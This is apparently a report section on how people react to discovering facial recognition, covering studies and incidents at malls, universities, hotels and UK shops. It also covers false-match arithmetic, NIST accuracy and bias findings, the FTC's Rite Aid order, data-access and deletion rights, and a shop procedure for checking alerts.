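For *Biometric Mirror* (2019), Wouters, Kelly and colleagues put a large screen in a public area of the University of Melbourne for 50 days. They used it to ask passers-by whether they wanted to see what computers knew about them. Anyone who raised a hand and stepped closer was photographed after a second request for consent. The software estimated people's age, gender and ethnicity, and then rated qualities such as attractiveness, aggressiveness and emotional stability, but it did not identify them.

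People had therefore agreed to an analysis, but learned only as the results appeared that the software would rate their character. At the end, the screen prompted them to imagine a consequence. Someone rated aggressive, for example, might read that the police now had the data and were monitoring them. Users could stop at any time by covering their eyes or walking away, and a final screen explained how to have the data removed.

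The researchers made the ratings unreliable on purpose, to show how such systems go wrong. They had trained the software on strangers' impressions of 2,222 photographs, most of them of white Americans.

Of 798 sessions, 653 ran to the end. The largest group who left early, 77 people, stopped when the screen showed their age. One user asked the researchers to delete their data, and nobody complained through any of the channels on the information sheet. People laughed at the results, photographed them and compared them with friends. Two-thirds of the sessions involved more than one person, which may have encouraged joking.

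The 40 people the researchers interviewed were more serious. Most knew of face analysis only in policing and were comfortable with it there. They became worried when the interviewer told them that shops and recruiters used similar technology. This is one of the few times researchers have recorded how people react when they learn that scanning might already affect them, but they were reacting to a general statement, not to news that a particular shop had scanned them.

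The project also shows that publicity is a poor measure of behaviour. It prompted 155 news articles and 2,588 social media messages, but these do not show whether any user felt harmed. Those who contacted the team included a face recognition supplier that wanted to add the deliberately flawed system to its products, and three recruitment companies interested in working together.

### Hotel guests and university staff

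Greiffenhagen, Xu and Reeves (2022), in *The Work to Make Facial Recognition Work*, filmed guests at three largely unstaffed hotels in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, China, between 2019 and 2021. Guests placed an identity card on a kiosk, which announced that it was recognising their face and told them to close their eyes, shake their head and open their mouth. Guests could not miss this verification. The hotels advertised their automation, and some guests came for the novelty.

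The recordings show what people did rather than what they remembered or predicted. Of 361 guests whom the kiosk eventually recognised, only 79 succeeded in the first round of instructions. Many took off hats, glasses or masks before the kiosk gave any instructions. Others stepped back, or closed their eyes harder when the kiosk repeated an instruction. In 47 cases, a guest whose eyes were already open responded to "open your eyes" by opening them wider.

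Some roommates who were not checking in moved out of the camera's view, and one guest told her companion to go away and then to go further. They mostly seemed to be helping the kiosk find the right face, so this is poor evidence that they wanted to protect their privacy. Guests' compliance is also poor evidence that they approved of face recognition, because they wanted their rooms, and people who dislike it may have booked elsewhere.

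Consent worked differently for the research than for the check-in. Prominent signs beside and on the kiosks explained the filming, and guests who objected could tell the researcher, say so to the camera or make a gesture. The university's ethics committee approved this arrangement.

Users of a face recognition system at an American university, where scanning was closer to compulsory, gave interviews for research published in 2022. They had agreed to talk about a system they already knew, so the interviews recorded how they remembered reacting, not their reactions at the moment of discovery. Besides privacy and bias, they worried that the system would weaken connections between people on campus. They cared about the technology itself and equally about how the administration had decided to install it, including whether it had given them timely and accurate information and treated them with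 respect.

### Five million templates from mall directories

In July 2018 a visitor to Chinook Centre, a shopping mall in Calgary, photographed a malfunctioning touchscreen directory. The screen showed computer code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The visitor posted the picture on Reddit, and news reports followed.

The mall's owner, Cadillac Fairview, had been running face analysis in directories at 12 malls across Canada since the end of May, after a test the year before. The cameras sat behind the glass around the screen, where they were hard to notice. Stickers on the mall doors mentioned video recording for safety and security and referred visitors to a privacy policy. The policy was about 5,000 words long and mentioned, in the middle, cameras that might help predict demographic information. A guest services employee was confused when investigators asked for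 a copy.

The company switched the software off the same month. It maintained that it had kept only anonymous estimates of age and gender. The *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and its counterparts in Alberta and British Columbia, found 5,061,324 face templates on an old server belonging to the company's supplier, Mappedin. Mappedin could not explain why it had stored them, because the programmer responsible had left. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had used them to identify shoppers.

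Some coverage was imprecise about what was collected. The regulators' own announcement, *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers' Images* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2020), refers to images in its headline, although the software overwrote each picture within moments and kept the template. The templates may also have come from fewer than five million shoppers, because the directories gave a new random number to anyone who left the camera's view and came back.

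Cadillac Fairview deleted the templates, except those it needed to keep for legal reasons, and trained its guest services staff in privacy. It disputed the findings and would not promise to ask for express opt-in consent if it used the technology again. The Alberta regulator received a complaint in August 2018, but the investigations began because of press reports. The investigations examined what the software collected and whether collecting it was lawful, not whether shoppers avoided the directories or the malls afterwards.

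Most of the people concerned can never know for certain whether they were scanned, because the templates had no names attached. This also hampered them in court in 2025, when the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to let shoppers sue Cadillac Fairview as a group, partly because it saw no factual basis for them to identify themselves as having viewed a directory in the relevant months.

### Vending machines at the University of Waterloo

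A software error also exposed the cameras at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. In February 2024 Lucas Di Pietro, an engineering student on his way home, saw a snack machine displaying an error in a program whose name included "FacialRecognition.App". He posted a photograph to a Reddit group with 96,000 members. According to the university's own account, other students then investigated. One turned off the lights, shone a phone torch at a small hole in the machine and looked for the reflection of a lens, then taped over the hole to see whether the machine still reacted when someone approached. Another found the manufacturer's sales brochures, which described how the machines collected customers' data.

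River Stanley, a student who wrote about the vending machines for a campus publication, said in CTV News' *'Facial recognition' error message on vending machine sparks concern*, "We wouldn't have known if it weren't for the application error." Students covered the holes in the machines with sticky tack, chewing gum and notes. Some also complained to the provincial regulator and asked for the machines to be removed.

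The university said it had not known about the technology and had started looking into it after seeing the students' posts, according to Global News' *Ontario university to remove vending machines due to facial recognition technology concerns*. The supplier had installed the 29 machines only in December. The software was off by the end of February, and the machines were removed from campus in March.

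The students had reason to object, although the program's name was misleading. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, in *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), found that the software detected faces and estimated age and gender, and found no evidence that anyone had kept the pictures. But the machines had captured identifiable images for milliseconds, without notice or legal authority. The regulator also criticised the university for skipping its privacy assessment because it had assumed the machines would handle only payment data.

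The covered holes are the clearest example of people physically resisting a camera after discovering it. Stanley's description is evidence that it happened, but nobody counted the students or machines involved. Sales would have been a better measure of avoidance. The machines recorded the time of every purchase, so comparing the weeks before and after the error message could have shown whether students stopped buying snacks. No one appears to have made this comparison, and the university says the data has since been permanently deleted.

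### Ring's Super Bowl advertisement

Ring publicised its own technology in a Super Bowl advertisement on 8 February 2026 for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for a lost dog in video from neighbours' outdoor cameras. Many viewers concluded that a network able to find a dog could also find a person. Some owners posted videos of themselves removing or smashing their cameras, and Senator Markey again urged Amazon to drop face recognition from its doorbells.

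Within days, Ring and Flock Safety, a company that sells number-plate cameras to American police forces, cancelled a planned partnership. Ring said the work would have taken more time and resources than expected. It kept Familiar Faces on sale and later launched it in Britain.

The backlash is weak evidence of how people react when they discover they have been scanned. The advertisement was about dogs, and viewers objected to what the system might do next. The people who destroyed cameras owned them, and a courier or neighbour who has been scanned does not have that option. The videos also do not show how many owners cancelled subscriptions or whether new customers replaced them.

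### How well the evidence supports each reaction

| Reaction | Where it appeared | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Waterloo students; Melbourne interviewees on hearing about shops | Good evidence that it occurs, none on how often |
| Anger | Complaints at Waterloo; videos after the Ring advertisement | Good evidence that some people feel it, none on what share |
| Resignation | Remarks in the Melbourne and café interviews | Weak, because nobody followed people over time |
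| Avoidance | Covered holes at Waterloo; free users in the café who favoured other wearers | Weak, with no figures for visits or sales |
| Altered behaviour | Filmed hotel guests; reports from the café | Strong for scans people cooperate with, moderate for the café |
| Indifference or amusement | Users of the Melbourne screen | Moderate, but only for people who had chosen to take part |

Public scandals make anger look more common than it probably is, because people who don't mind being scanned do not post about it or write to a regulator. Staged studies have the opposite bias. The Melbourne team counted the people who raised a hand but not those who saw the screen and walked past, and a person who strongly objects to face recognition is unlikely to let researchers run their photograph through PimEyes. The share of people who would be angry about an ordinary shop scan could be anywhere between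 what the scandals and the studies suggest.

Resignation is also easy to mistake for indifference. A Melbourne interviewee said that "the only way to opt-out is to not enter" a shopping mall, and someone who believes this may keep shopping there even if they mind being scanned. After a ten-minute trial, a café participant predicted that once everyone used such glasses, "the privacy issue kind of starts to go away". None of these studies returned to the same people weeks or months after the discovery, which would be needed to test that prediction.

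The reaction that matters most to a shop is avoidance, where customers stay away, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Surveys record only what people say they would do, and the cases where scanning was exposed mainly show protest. Regulators' files on Cadillac Fairview and Waterloo deal with the law. Customers of Bunnings and Kmart learned of the cameras from a consumer organisation, but the public backlash does not show how many of them stopped shopping there.

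### How to study a discovery ethically

Researchers can't easily study how people react to discovering a face scan, because ethics committees usually require them to tell participants about the study and get their agreement beforehand. Secretly scanning shoppers to see how they react would be doing what many people object to, and would probably break data-protection law in Britain or the EU.

The existing studies offer partial solutions. The hotel team observed someone else's system and let guests refuse filming on the spot. The café team withheld some details and explained them afterwards. In Melbourne, users could end a session with a gesture, and the information sheet listed a counselling service. Two colleagues objected during the pilot that no public page explained the purpose, so the team prepared one before opening the screen to the public.

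A study could combine these features and tell participants everything except whether and when they will be scanned. For example, a university could invite adults to try a new reading room on two visits, a week apart.

1. The consent form lists every measurement the researchers might use, such as door counters, noise meters and face recognition, and says that they will reveal at the end which ones they used. Participants tick each item separately. Anyone who refuses face recognition comes on a day when it is off, and the researchers report how many people refused.
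2. Only participants may enter the room, so the camera never measures a passer-by.
3. The researchers assign the others to groups at random. One group reads a clear sign about face recognition before entering. A second group sees no sign, but on the way out a screen greets them by name and tells them that a camera recognised them on arrival. A third group is not scanned and gets no message.
4. A week later everyone can choose between two marked doors. One uses face recognition, and the other has a member of staff who checks names, which takes a minute longer.
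5. The researchers record who comes back, which door they choose, and whether they cover their face, question staff or ask for their template to be deleted. Participants rate their comfort only after this, so that the questions do not influence the choice.
6. After the second visit the researchers explain the whole design and the reason for withholding part of it, show participants what the system stored, and delete the templates.
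7. For 30 days participants can withdraw their data without giving a reason, and they keep their payment.

The debriefing has to wait until after the second visit, because an explanation on the first day would change which door people choose. The wait is only a week. Anyone who is upset or asks directly should get the explanation and the deletion immediately.

Comparing the second group with the third shows how discovering a scan changes behaviour, and comparing the second with the first shows how much of that change comes from learning too late. If 20% of the unscanned group and 35% of those who found out afterwards chose the slower door, the calculation used earlier for shop signs gives 138 people per group. The researchers should recruit 154 per group to allow for one in ten dropping out or withdrawing.

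The right to withdraw can bias the results, because the angriest participants are the most likely to use it. Suppose 150 people in the second group complete both visits and 15 later withdraw. If 40 of the remaining 135 chose the slower door to avoid the camera, the share is 30%. The researchers no longer know which door the other 15 chose, but they can keep the number of withdrawals, which identifies nobody. The share of the full 150 would be 37% (55 people) if all 15 had avoided the camera and 27% (40 people) if none had. Publishing that range respects the withdrawals and shows how much they could change the result.

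The design still underestimates how shocked people would be to discover a real scan, because participants have ticked a box that mentions face recognition. An ethics committee would also have to decide whether consent to a measurement that may not take place is specific enough. A university reading room differs from a supermarket, where people may have nowhere else to buy food.

A retailer that already scans its customers could supply the missing figures without deceiving anyone. A chain with 50 such stores could pick 25 at random and have staff tell customers at the till that a camera had compared their face with a watchlist when they came in. The other 25 would keep their existing signs, as long as these met the legal requirements. The chain would then compare the number of purchases, total sales and complaints in the two sets of stores over two months. None of these measures requires data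 about individuals. The retailer would have to agree beforehand to publish the result even if sales fell.

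## Handling wrong matches and requests to see or delete a face record

Some customers learn that a shop uses face recognition only when staff wrongly accuse them of theft. Current software rarely confuses two people, but it makes so many comparisons that the mistakes add up.

### Why rare errors produce many false alerts

Suppose a shop has 2,000 people on its watchlist and 10,000 visitors a day, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. That makes 20 million comparisons and about 20 false alerts a day.

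Suppose also that ten people on the list come in that day and the software recognises nine of them. Staff get 29 alerts, of which nine, or 31%, are right. A guard who trusts every alert would stop the wrong person more than two-thirds of the time, even though the shop could truthfully say that 99.8% of innocent visitors trigger no alert. If only one listed person came in that day, about one alert in 23 would be right.

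The shop can shorten the list or raise the threshold. For the table below, we assume that cutting the list to 200 names keeps half of the offenders who come in, and that a higher threshold makes false matches ten times rarer but lowers the share of listed people recognised from 90% to 70%.

| Watchlist and threshold | False alerts a day | Offenders recognised, of ten who come in | Share of alerts that are right |
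|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 names, original threshold | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| 200 names, original threshold | 2 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 2,000 names, stricter threshold | 2 | 7 | 78% |
| 200 names, stricter threshold | 0.2 | 3.5 | 95% |

Each improvement lets more offenders through. With the short list and the strict threshold, staff can nearly always trust an alert, but six or seven of the ten offenders walk in unnoticed.

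Facewatch already shortens its lists by sending each shop only the entries from its area. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a 2022 complaint to the regulator put the radius at eight miles in London and 46 miles in very rural places. An eight-mile radius in London still covers millions of residents.

Real systems can do better than one false match in a million. At Holyhead, the Welsh ferry port, almost four million comparisons produced no alerts. If the false match rate were one in a million, the chance of that would be only about 2%. In the Foodstuffs supermarket trial in New Zealand, each store had about one alert every ten days that staff did not confirm. These unconfirmed alerts still made up almost a third of the total, because people on the lists also seldom came in.

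Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy, according to Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft*. That figure means little unless the company says what it is a percentage of. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, the 55,462 alerts Facewatch counted in May 2026 included about 11 mistakes. If the system wrongly flags 0.02% of visitors, a shop with 10,000 visitors a day would have two mistakes daily. SmarterArticles describes the figure as the company's own judgement of its matches, without an independent audit, which suggests it refers to alerts. Either way, it covers only whether the software recognised the right face, not whether that person had stolen anything.

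### What accuracy tests show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition software. For identification, it measures how often a search returns a match for someone who is not in the database, and how often it fails to find someone who is. In the example above these rates are 0.2% and 10%. In 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC failed to find 0.15% of people at a setting where one search in a thousand gave a false alarm, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The best systems have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier, reports that it came first in August in searches of 12 million police photographs, and that its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

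In *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother of NIST (2026) tested ten programs on pictures of himself. He put his 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with later pictures. The software ranked him first, with a high score, even from a 2014 photograph in full profile. It still performed poorly on a few harder pictures.

Old software is much worse at matching faces. Grother also compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Programs from 2024 and 2025 gave a strong match, but two from 2014 missed it. A shop should therefore ask its supplier which version it is buying and how often the supplier updates it.

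Face recognition loses much of this accuracy on shop cameras because the best results need a good picture. Grother's guideline for a suitable photograph allows the head to turn or tilt only about five degrees from straight ahead. A camera above a shop door films people from an angle while they walk, talk and look at their phones.

Bad pictures can make the software match the wrong people as well as miss the right ones. Grother shows a face only 32 pixels by 24 that scores highly against a stranger. False matches and misses both become more common as a head turns away from the camera. A shop can reduce false matches by not comparing small or sharply turned faces, but it will then miss some people on its list. Better cameras do not help with identical twins, whom the software usually cannot tell apart.

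#### Differences between groups

False matches are also more common for some groups than for others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports searches of a database of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. With one program, East Asian women triggered false alarms about 200 times as often as East European women. A small part of that gap arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them. West African women had 19 times the East European rate, although the database held fewer than half as many of them.

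These ratios come from one program and one database, so a shop cannot apply them to its own customers, but the causes of the errors are more general. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend strongly on the picture, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or hangs at the wrong height for very tall or short people. False matches occur even with excellent pictures, and one cause is that a program was trained on too few faces from a particular group. Better lighting in a shop will therefore help with misses much more than with this kind of false match.

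A small group can receive most of the false alerts. If 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 visitors belonged to a group with 20 times the false-alert rate of everyone else, they would receive about 14 of the 20 false alerts a day. The shop cannot fix this by changing the threshold, because the system applies the same one to everybody. It can choose software whose false-alert rates differ less between groups, and IDEMIA Public Security says its own is in the top tier on this measure.

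### How British shops came to accuse the wrong people

#### The software matched the wrong face

Big Brother Watch's *Private Sector Use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how staff at a Home Bargains store stopped Sara, a teenager, in 2024. They searched her bag and told her to leave, and she could no longer use other shops with Facewatch's facial recognition system. The company later admitted that its software and its "super-recogniser", a reviewer who is unusually good at recognising faces, had both mistaken her for someone else.

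The human check failed in the kind of case where it is hardest. The software had searched a long list for the face most like Sara's, and the reviewer had to tell the two people apart. A reviewer who knows the software is usually accurate may also hesitate to overrule it.

#### The shop had listed an innocent person

Byron Long, 66, went into a B&M store in Cardiff on 29 April 2025, and staff told him he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 three weeks earlier. Footage showed him paying £7 for cat treats. The BBC's *Man 'branded a thief' after shop's facial recognition error* reports that he had learned the footage was due for deletion in three days, which would have left him with no way to prove his innocence. B&M called it "a simple case of human error", apologised and offered a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch said its system had "worked exactly as it should" and that it deleted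 his data as soon as the shop reported the mistake. It also suspended the user who had submitted the entry.

Long's complaint reached the British regulator, the ICO. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) reported in February 2026, nearly ten months after the incident, that the ICO was seeking information from both companies. The ICO had warned Facewatch in a 2023 letter that further incidents could lead to enforcement. It does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.

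Other people ended up on the list in similar ways. Danielle Horan was twice accused and removed from shops after someone wrongly enrolled her, according to Big Brother Watch. The group also supports a 64-year-old woman whom Home Bargains listed over a disputed packet of paracetamol worth less than £1. Donaldson (2026) reported in *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* that Ian Clayton, 67, had to leave a Home Bargains in Chester in February 2026 because of a theft he had nothing to do with.

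Some innocent people may be put on watchlists deliberately. A former security guard said that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). The group had heard from 21 wrongly flagged people in a year, which is a minimum because few people would think of contacting a campaign group.

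The software recognised Long correctly, so better software would not have helped him. The weak point is that Facewatch relies on the shop's user to confirm that an accusation is accurate. A second person watching the footage before the entry went live would have seen him at the till.

#### Staff approached the wrong customer

Staff at Sainsbury's approached Warren Rajah instead of the real suspect, who was in the store at the same time. There was no error in the software or the list. Staff took his shopping and, when he asked why, reportedly pointed to a sign about face recognition. Sainsbury's apologised and gave him a £75 voucher, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*.

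It happened again in August 2026, when staff at another London branch removed Matt Arnold. Sainsbury's suspended the system in that store. OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026) attributes the mistake to the software. But Sostav's *Британский магазин приостановил ИИ-распознавание лиц после обвинения покупателя в краже* (2026), a Russian trade report, says the supermarket attributed it to an employee who mishandled a correct alert.

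Customers can seldom tell which of these things went wrong. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman whom staff at a Budgens accused of taking "loads of meat" a week earlier, though she had not been there for months. The software could have confused her with a thief, or somebody could have attached the wrong picture to the report, and only the record would show which.

Human error, not software, caused most of these incidents, as Facewatch and the retailers say. That is a poor defence of the system as a whole, which relies on people to add faces to the list and respond to alerts. Without the system, a guard's mistake about Horan would probably have stayed in one shop.

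Mistakes may soon have more serious consequences. Facewatch plans to alert the police about some matches within about four seconds, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). An innocent person on the list could then face a police officer, and any check that takes longer than that would come too late to stop the alert.

### The Rite Aid order

The strongest official response to wrong matches in shops came from the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it issued more than 900 alerts for a single enrolled person in over 130 stores, more than anyone could have visited in that time.

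Rite Aid staff confronted customers, banned some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl after false matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. False matches were more common in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had enrolled blurry pictures, had trained staff badly and had not tracked how often alerts were wrong. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled.

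The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and made it delete the pictures and any software developed from them. If it later used any automated biometric surveillance, it would have to:

- test the system for accuracy and bias before using it and regularly afterwards;
- tell people in writing when it enrolled them and when it acted against them because of a match, with limited exceptions;
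- investigate complaints and answer them in writing;
- shut the system down if it could not control the risks.

A shop often cannot notify people when it enrols them, because it may have their picture but no name or address. It can always explain why when it asks someone to leave, and a rule requiring this would have helped Rajah, Long and Clayton.

Nobody has seen these safeguards working in a Rite Aid store, because the company went bankrupt and closed its last shops in October 2025, before the ban ended. The order did not apply to other retailers. In December 2024 the FTC acted against a face recognition supplier, IntelliVision, over its claims about accuracy and bias, but it does not appear to have issued another order against a retailer for wrongly accusing customers.

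### What a scanned person can ask a British shop

In Britain, Facewatch presents itself as the data controller for its whole network, so it should answer for the watchlist. The shop holds the CCTV and can explain what its staff did, so it makes sense for anyone wrongly stopped to write to both on the same day. Clayton rang the number on the Facewatch poster and got a recording telling him to send an email. He learned why staff had stopped him only after he made a formal request for his data.

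| Request | What it can achieve | When the operator can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the entry, pictures and alerts, with their source and who received them | If disclosure would hamper the prevention or detection of crime |
| Correction | A change to a false accusation or a wrong picture | If the record is accurate |
| Restriction | A freeze on the entry while the operator checks it | If nobody disputes its accuracy and no other ground applies |
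| Erasure | Deletion of an entry that the operator has no lawful reason to keep | If it still lawfully needs the entry |
| Objection | An end to processing that causes the person particular difficulty | If it has compelling reasons, such as a proven record of violence |

The operator normally has a month to answer and cannot charge for an ordinary request. If it corrects or deletes an entry, it must also tell the businesses it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

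Customers should ask for the CCTV footage first, because shops delete it quickly. A customer who needs the footage for a legal claim can ask the shop to keep it. Once someone has requested their data, destroying it to avoid handing it over is a criminal offence.

Since June 2026, British organisations have had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. A customer who is not satisfied with the outcome can complain to the ICO, which can order changes or fine the company. The ICO cannot award compensation, so a customer who wants it has to sue.

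#### Sending a face to find out about a face

Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to learn that he was not on its database. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch objects that innocent people must "hand over even more personal data" to find out what they are accused of. Facewatch says it deletes the material once the person has proved their identity and uses it for nothing else.

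One reason for the demand is that many entries have no name, so the company needs a face to search for. It also needs to know that the face belongs to the person asking, or a jealous partner could send someone's photograph and learn what a shop suspects that person of. But someone whom staff have just stopped can give the time and the branch. The company could then find the alert in its log and compare it with the shop's footage, which already shows the customer's face. It would need a passport only if it had real doubts about who was asking.

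Deletion also cannot help a customer whom the software confuses with a listed thief, because the record is of the thief. The software will probably make the same mistake on the next visit unless the operator replaces the thief's picture with a better one, sets a stricter threshold for that entry or removes the entry.

### Asking a household to delete a face

Senator Markey asked whether people recorded by Ring cameras can formally request deletion from Amazon. Ring answered that they "should contact the device owner directly", saying the owner is best placed to find the videos. Markey (2026) objected that people would then have to make a separate request for every home they visit. Smalley reported in *Lawmaker calls facial recognition on doorbell cameras a ‘privacy nightmare’* that this could mean hundreds or thousands of homes for a delivery driver.

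Suppose Dan, the courier, delivers to 750 homes and one in 20 uses Familiar Faces. About 38 owners have his face on file, but he cannot tell which, so he has to ask all 750 to delete it. Each deletion lasts only until his next delivery to that home.

Amazon could not easily delete every profile of Dan for him, because it would have to search across customers' libraries, which Ring says it cannot do. Amazon could instead let Dan give the address and time of a delivery, and Ring would delete the profile that house's camera saved then, without searching anywhere else. With a setting that never stores unnamed faces, Dan would not need to make these requests.

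Dan's legal position depends on where he works. In Britain, if the owner and Ring are joint controllers, he can send his request to either of them, whatever they have agreed between themselves. Virginia's privacy act lets consumers make companies delete their data, but it does not cover couriers at work.

A doorbell can also match a face to the wrong name. If it labels a stranger "Dan", the owner may ignore someone they would otherwise have checked, and if it puts Dan's name on a clip of a parcel theft, the owner may accuse him. Owners should watch the clip before acting on a name.

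### After an alert

A careful shop treats an alert as a reason to look, and assumes that some alerts will be wrong.

1. Two trained people compare the new picture with the enrolled one, separately, before anyone approaches the customer. Each looks for differences as well as similarities, such as the shape of the ears or a scar. If either has doubts, staff do nothing.

2. One of them opens the entry and checks what the person is supposed to have done, when, and who reported it. If there is no footage or other evidence behind the accusation, nobody acts on it.

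3. Staff make sure that they have found the right person on the shop floor. They take the picture from the door with them and check the clothes, because a listed suspect and a similar-looking customer may both be in the aisles.

4. Unless there is an immediate danger, one member of staff speaks to the customer quietly, away from other shoppers. They say that the system has raised an alert and give the date of the alleged incident. If the customer denies it, staff check the record before they ask anyone to leave. They do not search bags or take shopping on the strength of a match.

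5. Staff log the time, the score, both reviewers' decisions and the outcome, and they save the CCTV at once. They record wrong alerts as carefully as right ones. The manager can then see whether one camera, one entry or one group of customers accounts for too many of them.

6. If the shop was wrong, it apologises in writing and says what happened. It tells the customer how to get a copy of the record, complain and claim compensation, and does not leave them to find the supplier's email address on a poster.

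7. The shop corrects the cause the same day. After a false accusation, it deletes the entry, confirms that every shop on the network has done so, and reviews everything else the same user submitted. After a false match, it replaces or removes the picture that caused it. If staff approached the wrong person, it keeps the alerts switched off in that branch until it has retrained them.
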